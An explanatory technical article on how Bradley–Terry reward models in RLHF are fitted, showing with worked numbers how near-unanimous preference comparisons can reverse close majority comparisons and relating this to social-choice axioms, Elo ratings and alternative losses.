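# How near-unanimous comparisons dominate Bradley–Terry reward models, and what label smoothing and clipped margins do about it

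## How a reward model is fitted to pairwise choices

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher the more people like the response. Training a language model requires far more judgments than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number from people, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the rest of the responses.

Developers usually fit a reward model to pairwise choices as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers first train a pretrained language model to imitate answers written by people. Next, they fit the reward model to people's choices between responses. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting far from its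 starting point. Mistakes in the reward model can therefore pass into the language model.

### Collecting the choices

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. In it, a user asks who the South African president is. One response reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response.

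Developers ask for comparisons because people find them much easier than giving calibrated scores. Some projects collect more information per prompt by showing people more than two responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example, had people choose the best of four responses because the annotator then reads the prompt only once. Others ask for a full ranking and split it into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons.

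The win rate p of a pair of responses is the share of people who prefer the first one. A pair that splits people 99 to 1 is a near-unanimous comparison, and one that splits them 55 to 45 is a close comparison. The theory treats p as known, although most datasets have only one judgment per pair.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting rewards to choices requires a rule that connects the two. The default is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess in 1928, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the reward gap, the reward of the first response minus that of the second:

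P(first preferred) = σ(reward gap), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of −1 gives 27%. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward means nothing by itself. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a score of 0.8, which has no stable meaning from one prompt to another.

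Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one set of assumptions that leads to this curve. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, much like the normal distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around a shared true value, which is a lot to assume when people want different things.

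Hamilton and colleagues describe another route, through odds. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, the model requires A to beat C at 9 to 1. Odds multiply along a chain, so their logarithms add, as reward gaps do.

Now suppose that n people judge a pair and a share p of them prefer the first response. If the reward gap is g, the log-likelihood of their choices is

L(g) = n [ p ln σ(g) + (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g)) ]

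Maximum likelihood means choosing the rewards that make the sum of L over all pairs as large as possible. (Software usually puts a minus sign in front, calls the result a loss and minimises it.)

For one pair taken alone the answer is simple. The slope of L with respect to g is n(p − σ(g)). It is positive while the predicted win rate is below the observed one and negative once it is above, so L peaks where σ(g) = p. Solving for g gives

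g = ln( p / (1 − p) )

This quantity is the log-odds of p, and it is the gap that best fits the pair's own data. Ten people and a thousand people give the same gap if they split in the same proportion, though with a thousand the log-likelihood falls away from its peak a hundred times as fast. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that the loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions) between observed and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

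| Win rate | Target reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 100% | infinite |

The targets grow faster as agreement approaches 100%. Going from 55% to 90% takes 35 more people in a hundred and adds 2.00 to the target, while going from 99% to 99.9% takes only nine more in a thousand and adds 2.31. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to the log-odds scale because a small gain near certainty counts for as much as a much larger one near an even split.

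When all annotators prefer the same response, the likelihood has no peak, because every increase in the reward gap raises it further. Small samples produce such pairs easily. If 80% of the population prefers a response, three randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the gap that maximises the likelihood will then be infinite instead of 1.39. In practice, rewards stay finite because developers regularise the model, which restrains the growth of the rewards during training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this restraint is important.

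### Separate scores and shared features

Everything so far concerns one pair. With many pairs, the result depends on how the model produces its rewards, which it can do in two quite different ways.

One approach is to give every item its own score. This suits a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models and the organisers use the votes to rank the models. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model on average. *DSArena* (2026) ranks data-science agents in the same way, and penalises large scores to stabilise the estimates for agents that win or lose nearly all their comparisons.

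Separate scores do not work for a reward model. N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, because each response meets just one rival, and the model also has to score responses that nobody has judged. So it computes the reward from features of the response:

reward = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here x is the vector of a response's features, and θ holds one coefficient per feature, the same for all responses. The reward gap between two responses is then θ·d, where d is the first response's features minus the second's. Fitting θ is ordinary logistic regression on these differences.

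Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, whether the response cites a source (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words, with coefficients 1.5 and −0.2. A 300-word response with a citation scores 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, and a 100-word response without one scores −0.2. The gap is 1.1, so the model predicts that 75% of people prefer the response with the citation. The same coefficients apply to all responses. If a new batch of comparisons raises the citation coefficient to 2.5, every response with a citation scores 1 point higher on every prompt, including responses that weren't in the batch.

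A language model computes its own features. The network turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and an output layer uses that list to predict the next word. To build a reward model, developers replace the output layer with one that returns a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes this replacement. If the new layer is linear and the representation stays fixed, the reward is θ·x, where x is the representation, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. Developers often train the representation along with the last layer, so *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats the linear model as a convenient special case. Direct preference optimization uses the same loss but trains the language model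 on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is then a multiple of the log of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under a fixed reference model.

Sharing parameters across prompts lets a reward model generalise, but it can also stop the model from fitting every pair. Suppose that in each of two pairs, the responses differ only in whether they cite a source. On a medical question, 99% of people prefer the cited response. On a request for a joke, 45% do. Separate scores for the four responses would match both rates exactly, with gaps of 4.60 and −0.20, but a single citation coefficient gives both pairs the same gap. With equal numbers of judgments on the two pairs, the likelihood is highest when the predicted win rate is the average of the two, 72%, which means a coefficient of 0.94. The cited joke then has the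 higher reward, although 55% of people prefer the other one.

A richer model could avoid this, but it would need a feature for citations in medical answers. A feature that only marks medical prompts would not help, because both responses to a prompt have it and it cancels out of the gap.

Richer features do not remove every conflict. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example with three responses, where two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit each comparison exactly, the preferred response's reward must be ln 2 higher than the other's. The differences around the loop would then add up to 3 ln 2, but they must add up to zero, so no set of rewards can fit all three comparisons.

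### Reversals, two axioms and the Borda score

The joke pair is an example of a reversal, a pair in which the fitted reward is higher for the response that fewer people preferred. Reversals matter because the next stage of training can amplify them. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher-reward responses. With β = 10, a reward gap of only 0.44 in the wrong direction multiplies the odds in favour of the less popular response by about 80.

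*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) adapts two requirements for rankings from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that a response everyone prefers to another receive the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted ranking to follow every majority preference whenever some achievable ranking does so. For example, if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and some choice of coefficients ranks them A, B, C, then the fitted model must rank them that way. In the citation example, no coefficient satisfies both majorities, so the reversed joke does not violate this requirement.

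The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against all the others. A response that beats one of its two rivals 60% of the time and the other 80% of the time scores 0.70. Halpern and colleagues reproduce a theorem that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by Borda score if each response's reward is fitted freely and every pair gets the same number of judgments. This holds because, at the peak of the likelihood, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, and a higher reward always means a higher average predicted win rate.

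That ranking can contradict a majority even though no features are involved. Suppose 100 people compare three responses to one prompt, and 55 prefer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and 99 prefer B to C. The Borda scores are 0.575 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.205 for C. With C's reward set to zero, maximum likelihood gives A a reward of 1.15 and B 1.59, so B ranks above A even though 55 of the 100 people prefer A.

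| Pair | Observed win rate | Target gap | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 0.20 | −0.44 | 39% |
| A over C | 60% | 0.41 | 1.15 | 76% |
| B over C | 99% | 4.60 | 1.59 | 83% |

The fit ranks B above A, although a narrow majority preferred A. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would have matched all three majorities, so the fit violates pairwise majority consistency. The near-unanimous preference for B over C causes the reversal. If only 60 people had preferred B to C, B's Borda score would have been 0.525 and A would have ranked first. Even so, the fitted gap between B and C is 1.59, about a third of its target.

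Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality when each response's score can be set independently, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues proved that the fitting can break both axioms when scores depend on shared features. A reward model with a few thousand coefficients and many more comparisons will generally miss some of its targets, so it matters which comparisons determine the fit.

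## Calculating how much each comparison influences the fit

Every comparison pulls on the coefficients of a reward model, and the likelihood determines how hard and in which direction. A pair's log-likelihood has slope n(p − σ(g)) with respect to its reward gap g, and the gap is θ·d, where d is the feature difference. Raising one coefficient slightly raises the gap by that amount times the matching entry of d. Multiplying the two slopes and adding over all pairs gives the gradient of the log-likelihood:

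gradient = Σ n (p − σ(θ·d)) d

The pair's gradient weight is the factor p − σ(θ·d), the observed win rate minus the predicted one. If 99% of people prefer the first response and the model predicts 72%, the gradient weight is 0.27. Training then moves the coefficients along d, which raises the first response's reward relative to the second's. The order of the responses doesn't matter, because swapping them reverses the sign of both the gradient weight and d.

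Sun and colleagues trace logistic regression on feature differences to a 1973 paper by Springall, who predicted each competitor's strength from a linear combination of its features. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford University course slides, summarizes the formula as "surprise drives learning", since a result barely changes a model that already predicts it.

### The condition at the optimum

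At the peak of the log-likelihood the gradient is zero, so

Σ n p d = Σ n σ(θ·d) d

This is one equation per feature. For a yes-or-no feature such as a citation, the equation covers the pairs in which only one response has a citation. Across those pairs, the number of times people chose the response with the citation must equal the number the model predicts. Hamilton and colleagues call this "observed equals expected" and note that it holds for exponential families, a class of statistical models. The match between observed and predicted wins that produces the Borda ranking is the special case in which every item has its own score. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits it to Fienberg (1979).

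The model's predicted total has to match the observed total, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. In the earlier example, suppose the medical question and the joke each have 100 judgments. People chose the cited response 99 times for the medical question and 45 times for the joke, 144 in all. The fitted model predicts 72 for each, which also adds up to 144. Its prediction is 27 too low for the medical question and 27 too high for the joke, so the errors cancel.

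One large error can also cancel many small ones, so a single near-unanimous comparison can keep the model predicting the wrong winner in several close comparisons.

### Four ways to compare a 99% pair with a 55% pair

How much more a near-unanimous comparison counts than a close one depends heavily on what one measures.

| Measure | 99% pair | 55% pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gap | 4.60 | 0.20 | 23 |
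| Gradient weight at zero gap | 0.49 | 0.05 | 9.8 |
| Loss from predicting an even split, in nats | 0.637 | 0.005 | 127 |
| Curvature p(1 − p) at the exact fit | 0.0099 | 0.2475 | 0.04 |

The target gap is the log-odds of the win rate. The other three measures are per judgment, so a pair's total influence is proportional to its number of judgments.

The gradient weight at zero gap is a comparison's pull on the coefficients when the model rates both responses equally. The model then gives each response a 50% chance of winning, so the weight is p − ½, the centred win rate.

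The third row is the drop in average log-likelihood per judgment when the model predicts 50% instead of the observed win rate. It is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Near an even split, the drop is about twice the square of the centred win rate. A pair with ten times the centred win rate therefore has about a hundred times the drop, which is the main reason the ratio is as large as 127.

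Curvature, in the last row, is by contrast 25 times smaller for the 99% pair than for the 55% pair when each gap is near its target. It measures how quickly the pull returns when a gap moves off its target. If other comparisons push both gaps 0.5 below their targets, the prediction for the 99% pair falls from 99% to 98.4%, which raises the loss by 0.0015 nats per judgment. The prediction for the 55% pair falls to 43%, which reverses the predicted preference and raises the loss by 0.031 nats per judgment, about 21 times as much.

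This curvature, called the Fisher information, determines how precisely the gap can be estimated. With 100 judgments on each pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.20 for the 55% pair and 1.0 for the 99% pair. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, Bong and Rinaldo (2022) write the information as 1/(e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2))², which equals σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) and shrinks as the gap widens. They note that most earlier error bounds for the Bradley–Terry model avoided this problem by assuming that win probabilities stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

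A large standard error matters less if the only question is which response people prefer. The 99% pair's estimate is more than four standard errors from zero, so the preferred response is hardly in doubt. The 55% pair's estimate is only one standard error from zero, and a random hundred people will favour the less popular response about 13% of the time. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use this difference to decide which pairs to send to annotators. They see little reason to buy more labels for a pair whose confidence interval is wide but entirely above zero, and would rather spend the money on a pair whose interval is narrower but includes zero.

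### Distant targets with little weight

It may seem odd that the pair with the largest target and the strongest initial pull should also have the least curvature. Newton's method, a standard way to fit logistic regression, shows how these fit together. It replaces the log-likelihood with a parabola at the current coefficients, moves to the parabola's peak, and repeats. Each step amounts to a weighted least-squares problem, which is to choose θ to minimise

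Σ n w (z − θ·d)²

where w = σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), z = g + (p − σ(g))/w, and g is the pair's current gap. The fit tries to bring each gap to a working target z, and w is the weight on missing it.

Regressing the observed log-odds directly on the features doesn't work for single judgments. As Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Logistic Regression and Newton's Method* (2011) explain, each label is either 0 or 1, so its log-odds are minus or plus infinity. The working target replaces the log-odds with a straight-line approximation around the current prediction, which is always finite.

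For a 99% pair fitted by itself, starting from a gap of zero, the steps are as follows.

| Current gap | Working target | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 0.250 |
| 1.96 | 3.01 | 0.108 |
| 3.01 | 3.83 | 0.045 |
| 3.83 | 4.37 | 0.021 |
| 4.60 | 4.60 | 0.010 |

For a 99% pair, the working target starts at 1.96 and approaches 4.60 only as the model's predicted gap does, while the weight falls from 0.25 to a twenty-fifth of that value. A 55% pair starts with a working target of 0.20 and the same weight, and one step nearly fits it. In general, the first working target is four times the centred win rate (the win rate minus ½). The lecture notes *Logistic Regression* use this to approximate maximum likelihood when all the gaps are small. Ordinary least squares on 4(Y − ½), where Y is the 0-or-1 label, then gives nearly the same coefficients.

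The curvature at the target is a poor guide to the pull far from it. If the 99% pair's log-likelihood were a parabola with curvature 0.0099 everywhere, its pull at zero gap would be 0.0099 × 4.60, or about 0.045, slightly less than the 55% pair's 0.05. The real pull is 0.49, because the curvature rises towards 0.25 as the gap shrinks. As the gap falls below the target, the log-likelihood therefore drops very little at first and much faster later.

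The information a comparison contributes depends on the win rate the model predicts, not the observed one. So the statement in the Stanford University slides that comparisons with a clear winner contribute little information holds only when the model predicts a clear winner. In the citation example, both pairs have a fitted gap of 0.94 and a predicted win rate of 72%, so both have a curvature of 0.20. The 99% pair has low curvature only if the model can give it a large gap, which it often can't do when pairs conflict over a shared feature.

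### The limit on a judgment's pull

A unanimous pair has an infinite target, but its influence on each gradient step is bounded because the gradient weight is a difference between two numbers from 0 to 1. At zero gap, the weight is p − ½, where p is the agreement rate, so its magnitude is at most one half. It rises only from 0.49 at 99% agreement to 0.499 at 99.9% and 0.5 at 100%.

If the model favours the wrong response, the weight can be larger, though always below 1. The weight shrinks once the model favours the right response. A 99% pair with a gap of 2.75 has a gradient weight of 0.05, the same as a 55% pair at zero gap. A unanimous pair's weight never reaches zero, but it falls to 0.01 at a gap of 4.60.

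Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' objection to the log-odds scale therefore applies more to the targets than to the pulls. It is strongest when the model is flexible enough to reach its targets, because the log-odds then determine the size of the rewards.

The same arithmetic applies when each pair has only one judgment, which makes every pair trivially unanimous, with a weight of one half at zero gap. If 100 different medical pairs have the same feature difference and 99 of the judgments favour the cited response, their gradients add up to the gradient of a single pair that 100 people judged 99 to 1.

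The limit applies to the gradient weight, but a comparison's effect on the coefficients also depends on the length of d. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) splits the gradient of a neural reward model into these two factors, the prediction error and the distance between the two responses' representations. The split is exact for the final linear layer. For the layers below it, the paper derives an upper bound of the same form and reports the same pattern in gradients measured on real models.

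Xie and colleagues use examples to show why the distance between two responses can be misleading. A refusal of a harmful request and an answer to it are far apart in the representation, while two programs that differ by one logical error are close together, even though the error makes one of them useless. With the same prediction error, the first pair changes the model much more than the second. To counter this, they weight each pair's loss in inverse proportion to the distance between its responses.

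### One shared feature

With a single feature, one sum determines the direction of the fit. The reward gap of each pair is θd, where θ and d are now single numbers, so the sign of θ determines how every pair is ranked. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the ranking right, although the size of the gaps still affects how much the later training stage changes the language model.

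The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is Σ n(p − σ(θd))d. As θ increases, σ(θd)d increases for every pair with a nonzero d, whether d is positive or negative, so the slope steadily falls. At θ = 0 every prediction is one half, and the slope is

S = Σ n (p − ½) d

If S is positive, the log-likelihood is rising at zero and at every negative θ, so its peak is at a positive θ. If S is negative, the peak is at a negative θ, and if S is zero, the peak is at zero. The fitted coefficient therefore always has the same sign as S, and the log-odds do not appear in S.

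Now suppose that one pair favours citations 99 to 1, and that in k other pairs people prefer the response without a citation by 55 to 45. All the pairs have the same number of judgments, and the responses in each differ only in the citation. Per judgment, the near-unanimous comparison adds 0.49 to S and each close comparison subtracts 0.05. It therefore takes ten close comparisons to make S negative, since nine subtract only 0.45 and ten subtract 0.50.

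With nine close comparisons, the fitted coefficient is only 0.016, but that is enough to reverse all nine. With ten, it is −0.004, which reverses only the near-unanimous comparison. In both cases the model predicts close to 50% for every pair, so it has learned very little about citations.

The fit favours the cited response because a slight majority of the individual judgments do. With 100 judgments per pair, the near-unanimous comparison contributes 99 judgments for the cited response and the nine close comparisons contribute 45 each, which makes 99 + 9 × 45 = 504 of the 1,000 judgments. When the feature differences all have the same size, maximum likelihood with one feature favours whichever kind of response received more judgments in total, with every judgment counted once.

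A unanimous pair has exactly as much influence on the fit as ten close comparisons, even though its target gap is infinite. If influence were proportional to the target gap, a unanimous pair would outweigh any number of close comparisons, and the 99% pair would outweigh 22 of them, since 4.60/0.20 is about 23.

Removing a pair is another way to measure its influence. A single Newton step gives a good estimate of the result:

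change in θ ≈ −H⁻¹ n (p − σ(θ·d)) d

Here H is the total curvature of the remaining pairs, which is Σ nσ(1 − σ)d² with one feature and a matrix with several. In the nine-to-one example, the formula predicts that dropping the near-unanimous comparison will lower the coefficient by 0.216, and refitting lowers it by 0.217. Dropping one of the close comparisons raises it by 0.024. The near-unanimous comparison has nine times the influence of a close one because, at the optimum, its error balances nine equal errors in the opposite direction.

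The number of close comparisons needed to outweigh the 99% pair depends on the size of the feature differences. If the feature is length and the close comparisons involve differences twice as large as the 99% pair's, each subtracts 0.10 and five are enough. For models with more features, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, assume that each person judges responses by a linear function of the features. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit can break Pareto optimality if the differences are larger in some directions than in others, even when the comparisons cover all directions evenly. If coverage is even, the differences are equal in size, and at least two people's preferences point in different directions, Pareto optimality holds, but pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

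### Replacing the logistic loss

Losses other than the logistic one also produce the nine reversals. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on one judgment, where x is the rejected response's reward minus the preferred one's. The Bradley–Terry loss is ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^x). Take any other convex loss with a positive slope ℓ′(0) at zero, so that the loss rises as the model starts to favour the rejected response.

At θ = 0, a judgment for the first response contributes −ℓ′(0)d to the slope of the total loss, and a judgment for the second contributes +ℓ′(0)d. Adding them up gives

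slope of the total loss at zero = −2 ℓ′(0) Σ n (p − ½) d = −2 ℓ′(0) S

Starting from zero, the total loss decreases in the direction of S. Because the loss is convex, any minimum lies in that direction. The choice of loss changes only the positive factor multiplying S.

In the example with the medical question and the joke, the Bradley–Terry loss gives a citation coefficient of 0.94. The exponential loss e^x gives 0.47 and the squared loss (1 + x)² gives 0.44. The hinge loss, which falls to zero once the preferred response leads by 1, gives exactly 1. The largest coefficient is more than twice the smallest, but all four losses give the cited joke the higher score.

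With several features, the sum S becomes a vector, and its direction no longer determines every pair's ranking. The shape of the loss can then affect which pairs are reversed, but switching to another convex loss does not in general solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that the fit can break both axioms under a broad class of convex losses, including the exponential and hinge losses. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the failures to rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, under any strictly convex, differentiable loss that is bounded below and has a positive slope at zero. Their example needs only two features and three voters.

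### Overweighted by what standard?

Whether the fit gives near-unanimous comparisons too much weight depends on how much they should have, and that question has at least three reasonable answers.

Majority counting gives each pair one vote for the response that most people prefer, however large the majority. By this standard, the Bradley–Terry fit overweights the 99% pair, because two close comparisons should outvote it but it outweighs nine. Ge and colleagues study a loss that penalises the model only for disagreeing with the majority on a pair. This loss satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but they also prove that every rule for choosing a linear ranking from majority directions alone can violate Pareto optimality. Such a rule treats 51% and 100% alike, so when it has to go against one of several majorities, it may go against a unanimous one, which few people would want.

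Linear counting weights each pair by its win rate minus 50%, so a 99% pair counts 9.8 times as much as a 55% pair. With one feature, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly as linear counting does, and there is no overweighting. The same is true when every response to a prompt has its own score and every pair has the same number of judgments, because the fit then ranks responses by their Borda scores. With two or more features, the two methods can disagree. The linear rule's target gap for a 99% pair is 1.96, but maximum likelihood keeps pushing the gap towards 4.60, which can worsen the fit to a close comparison.

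The third standard is the Bradley–Terry model itself. If some set of coefficients reproduces the true win rate of every pair, every gradient weight is zero at those coefficients, so the fit does not sacrifice accuracy on one pair to improve another. When the win rates are estimated from a limited number of judgments, maximum likelihood weights the pairs by their Fisher information, which in large samples gives the most precise estimates an unbiased method can achieve. By this standard the large targets are correct, and shrinking them would introduce an error.

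But the nine-to-one data cannot come from such a model. A single citation coefficient implies that a citation wins equally often in all ten pairs, yet it wins 99% of the time in one and 45% in the other nine. With 100 judgments per pair, chance is not a plausible explanation. The assumption that would justify the weights is therefore false, and the fit only minimises the average mismatch between predicted and observed win rates. The third row of the table shows this mismatch, on which a 99% pair counts 127 times as much as a 55% pair.

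## Finding the close comparisons that are reversed

When every response has its own score and every pair has the same number of judgments, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score. Ge and colleagues credit this result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, and Hollender and Kraiczy also cite a 2009 paper on Borda voting and Zermelo's ratings. The reversed pairs are therefore those in which the majority preferred the response with the lower Borda score, and they can be found without fitting the model. Finding them is harder when the scores depend on features that responses share.

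### Three players and no features

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) studies the Elo rating, best known from chess. Once Elo ratings settle, they are Bradley–Terry scores fitted by maximum likelihood. In the paper's three-player example, player 1 beats each of the others at rate γ and player 2 beats player 3 at rate δ. Both rates are above one half, so the correct order is 1, 2, 3 and there is no cycle.

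Player 1's Borda score is γ. Player 2's is the average of 1 − γ and δ. Player 2 therefore gets the higher rating when

(1 − γ + δ) / 2 > γ, which means δ > 3γ − 1

Bertrand and colleagues plot the combinations of γ and δ for which the ratings fail, and this line is the boundary of that region. If player 1 wins at least two thirds of the time, no value of δ can cause a reversal, because δ would have to exceed 1.

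With γ = 0.55, any δ above 0.65 reverses the order of players 1 and 2. At δ = 0.99, the fitted scores are about 0.97 for player 1, 1.48 for player 2 and 0 for player 3.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 55% | 37.5% |
| 1 over 3 | 55% | 72.5% |
| 2 over 3 | 99% | 81.5% |

All three predictions are wrong by 17.5 percentage points. At the optimum, each player's errors must add up to zero, and each player has only two opponents, so an error on one pair forces errors of equal size on the other two. An error of this size changes the predicted winner on the 55% pair but not on the 99% pair.

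The reversal does not require a near-unanimous comparison between players 2 and 3. Player 1's predicted win rate against player 2 is already 46.6% when δ is 75%, and it falls to 41.1% when δ is 90%. Raising δ from 99% to 100% makes the target gap infinite but lowers the prediction only from 37.5% to 37.1%, because the influence of any one judgment is limited.

Ordinary rankings can produce these win rates. Suppose 55 people rank the players 1, 2, 3, another 44 rank them 2, 3, 1, and one person ranks them 3, 2, 1. Player 1 then wins 55% of the time against each opponent, and player 2 wins 99% of the time against player 3. Nobody ranks player 2 last, while 45 people rank player 1 last, so player 2 arguably deserves first place.

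The same calculation works for any number of responses. If a share p of people prefer response 1 to response 2, the fit reverses the pair when

Σ (p₂ⱼ − p₁ⱼ) > 2p − 1

where the sum runs over all the other responses j, and p₁ⱼ and p₂ⱼ are the win rates of responses 1 and 2 against j. For a 55% pair the right-hand side is 0.10. With one other response, response 2 needs a win rate against it that is more than ten points higher than response 1's. With ten others, an average advantage of just over one point is enough, so long lists of responses make close pairs easier to reverse.

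Sometimes the two sides of a comparison get equal ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes three agents, A, B and C, that compete in five sports. C finishes ahead of A in most events and ahead of B in most events, yet Elo gives A and C the same rating because their Borda scores are equal.

### Unequal numbers of judgments

Extra judgments on the close pair can remove the reversal. If the close pair has w times as many judgments as each of the others, the right-hand side of the condition becomes w(2p − 1). In the three-player game the threshold is

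w = (δ − γ) / (2γ − 1) = 0.44 / 0.10 = 4.4

If each of the other pairs has 100 judgments, players 1 and 2 would need to be compared more than 440 times for player 1 to rank above player 2.

The order can therefore depend on who meets whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that there are always two match schedules that lead to different final ratings, unless the log-odds of the win rates add up along every chain of players. The proof uses schedules with no loops, in which the fit can match every observed win rate exactly. In the three-player game, the ratings change with the schedule even though the players' abilities stay the same. If players 1 and 2 each play only player 3, player 2's rating is 4.39 higher than player 1's. If players 1 and 3 each play only player 2, player 1's rating is 0.20 higher than player 2's.

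Duplicates have a similar effect. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The fit predicts that A beats C 78% of the time with one copy of B, but only about 63% with ten copies, because most of A's and C's matches are then against B. Near-identical responses in a preference dataset could distort the fit in the same way.

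In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia study a wide class of models, including Bradley–Terry, in which each response has its own score. They show that an extra judgment for a over b can only raise a's score, and lower b's, relative to every other response. The models also satisfy Pareto efficiency, which means that if a beats b, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other response, then b cannot score higher than a. But they fail pairwise majority consistency. The paper explains this failure as a trade-off in which the models fit a strong preference even when that means overriding a majority elsewhere, and it does not regard the counterexamples as pathological.

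Ge and colleagues point out that this negative result relies heavily on giving some pairs more comparisons than others. In the three-player game, every pair has the same number of comparisons, and a violation still occurs.

Unequal counts can produce more extreme cases, though. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a dataset in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once, and c beats a once. Every pair is unanimous, but the preferences form a loop, so no ranking can agree with all three. Maximum likelihood puts a above b by 4.69 and c halfway between them, which reverses both single judgments.

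### A reversal through shared features

Suppose a reward model has two features, whether the spelling is corrected (1 or 0) and the number of useful examples. One prompt has four responses: a plain draft (0, 0), the draft with its spelling corrected (1, 0), the draft with one example added (0, 1), and the draft with two examples added (0, 2). People compare three pairs.

| Pair | Feature difference | Prefer the first | Judgments |
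|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected vs plain | (1, 0) | 99% | 100 |
| One example vs plain | (0, 1) | 80% | 100 |
| Corrected vs two examples | (1, −2) | 45% | 20 |

Almost everyone wants the spelling corrected, and most people want an example. When they have to choose between corrected spelling and two examples, a small majority takes the examples. (Nine people out of twenty could easily be chance, so assume that 45% is also the rate in the whole population.)

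The coefficients θ = (1, 1) agree with all three majorities, giving reward gaps of 1, 1 and −1. Maximum likelihood instead gives θ = (3.49, 1.65).

| Pair | Target gap | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected vs plain | 4.60 | 3.49 | 97.0% |
| One example vs plain | 1.39 | 1.65 | 83.9% |
| Corrected vs two examples | −0.20 | +0.19 | 54.8% |

The fit gives the corrected draft a higher reward than the draft with two examples, although 55% of people prefer the examples.

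The fit reverses the close comparison because it gives correct spelling too much weight relative to examples. On the log-odds scale, correcting the spelling is worth 4.60 and an example is worth 1.39, so the correction is worth 3.3 examples. On the scale of centred win rates, the values are 0.49 and 0.30, so it is worth 1.6 examples. Most people's choices in the close comparison imply that it is worth less than two. Without the judgments on the close pair, maximum likelihood would give a gap of +1.82 in favour of the correctly spelled response. The 20 judgments reduce the gap to +0.19 but don't change its sign.

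A least-squares fit to the centred win rates, with each pair weighted by its number of judgments, ranks all three pairs correctly. Its coefficients are 0.496 and 0.288, which give the close pair a gap of −0.08. Both fits use the same data, features and counts, so in this example the log-odds scale causes the reversal.

When the model is fitted by Newton's method, the reversal happens at the third step. The first step, from zero coefficients, is four times the least-squares solution and gives the close pair a gap of −0.32. The gap is −0.01 after the second step and +0.16, which has the wrong sign, after the third. By then the model already predicts that about 95% of people will prefer the corrected draft to the plain one, and the spelling coefficient is still increasing, which moves that prediction closer to 99%.

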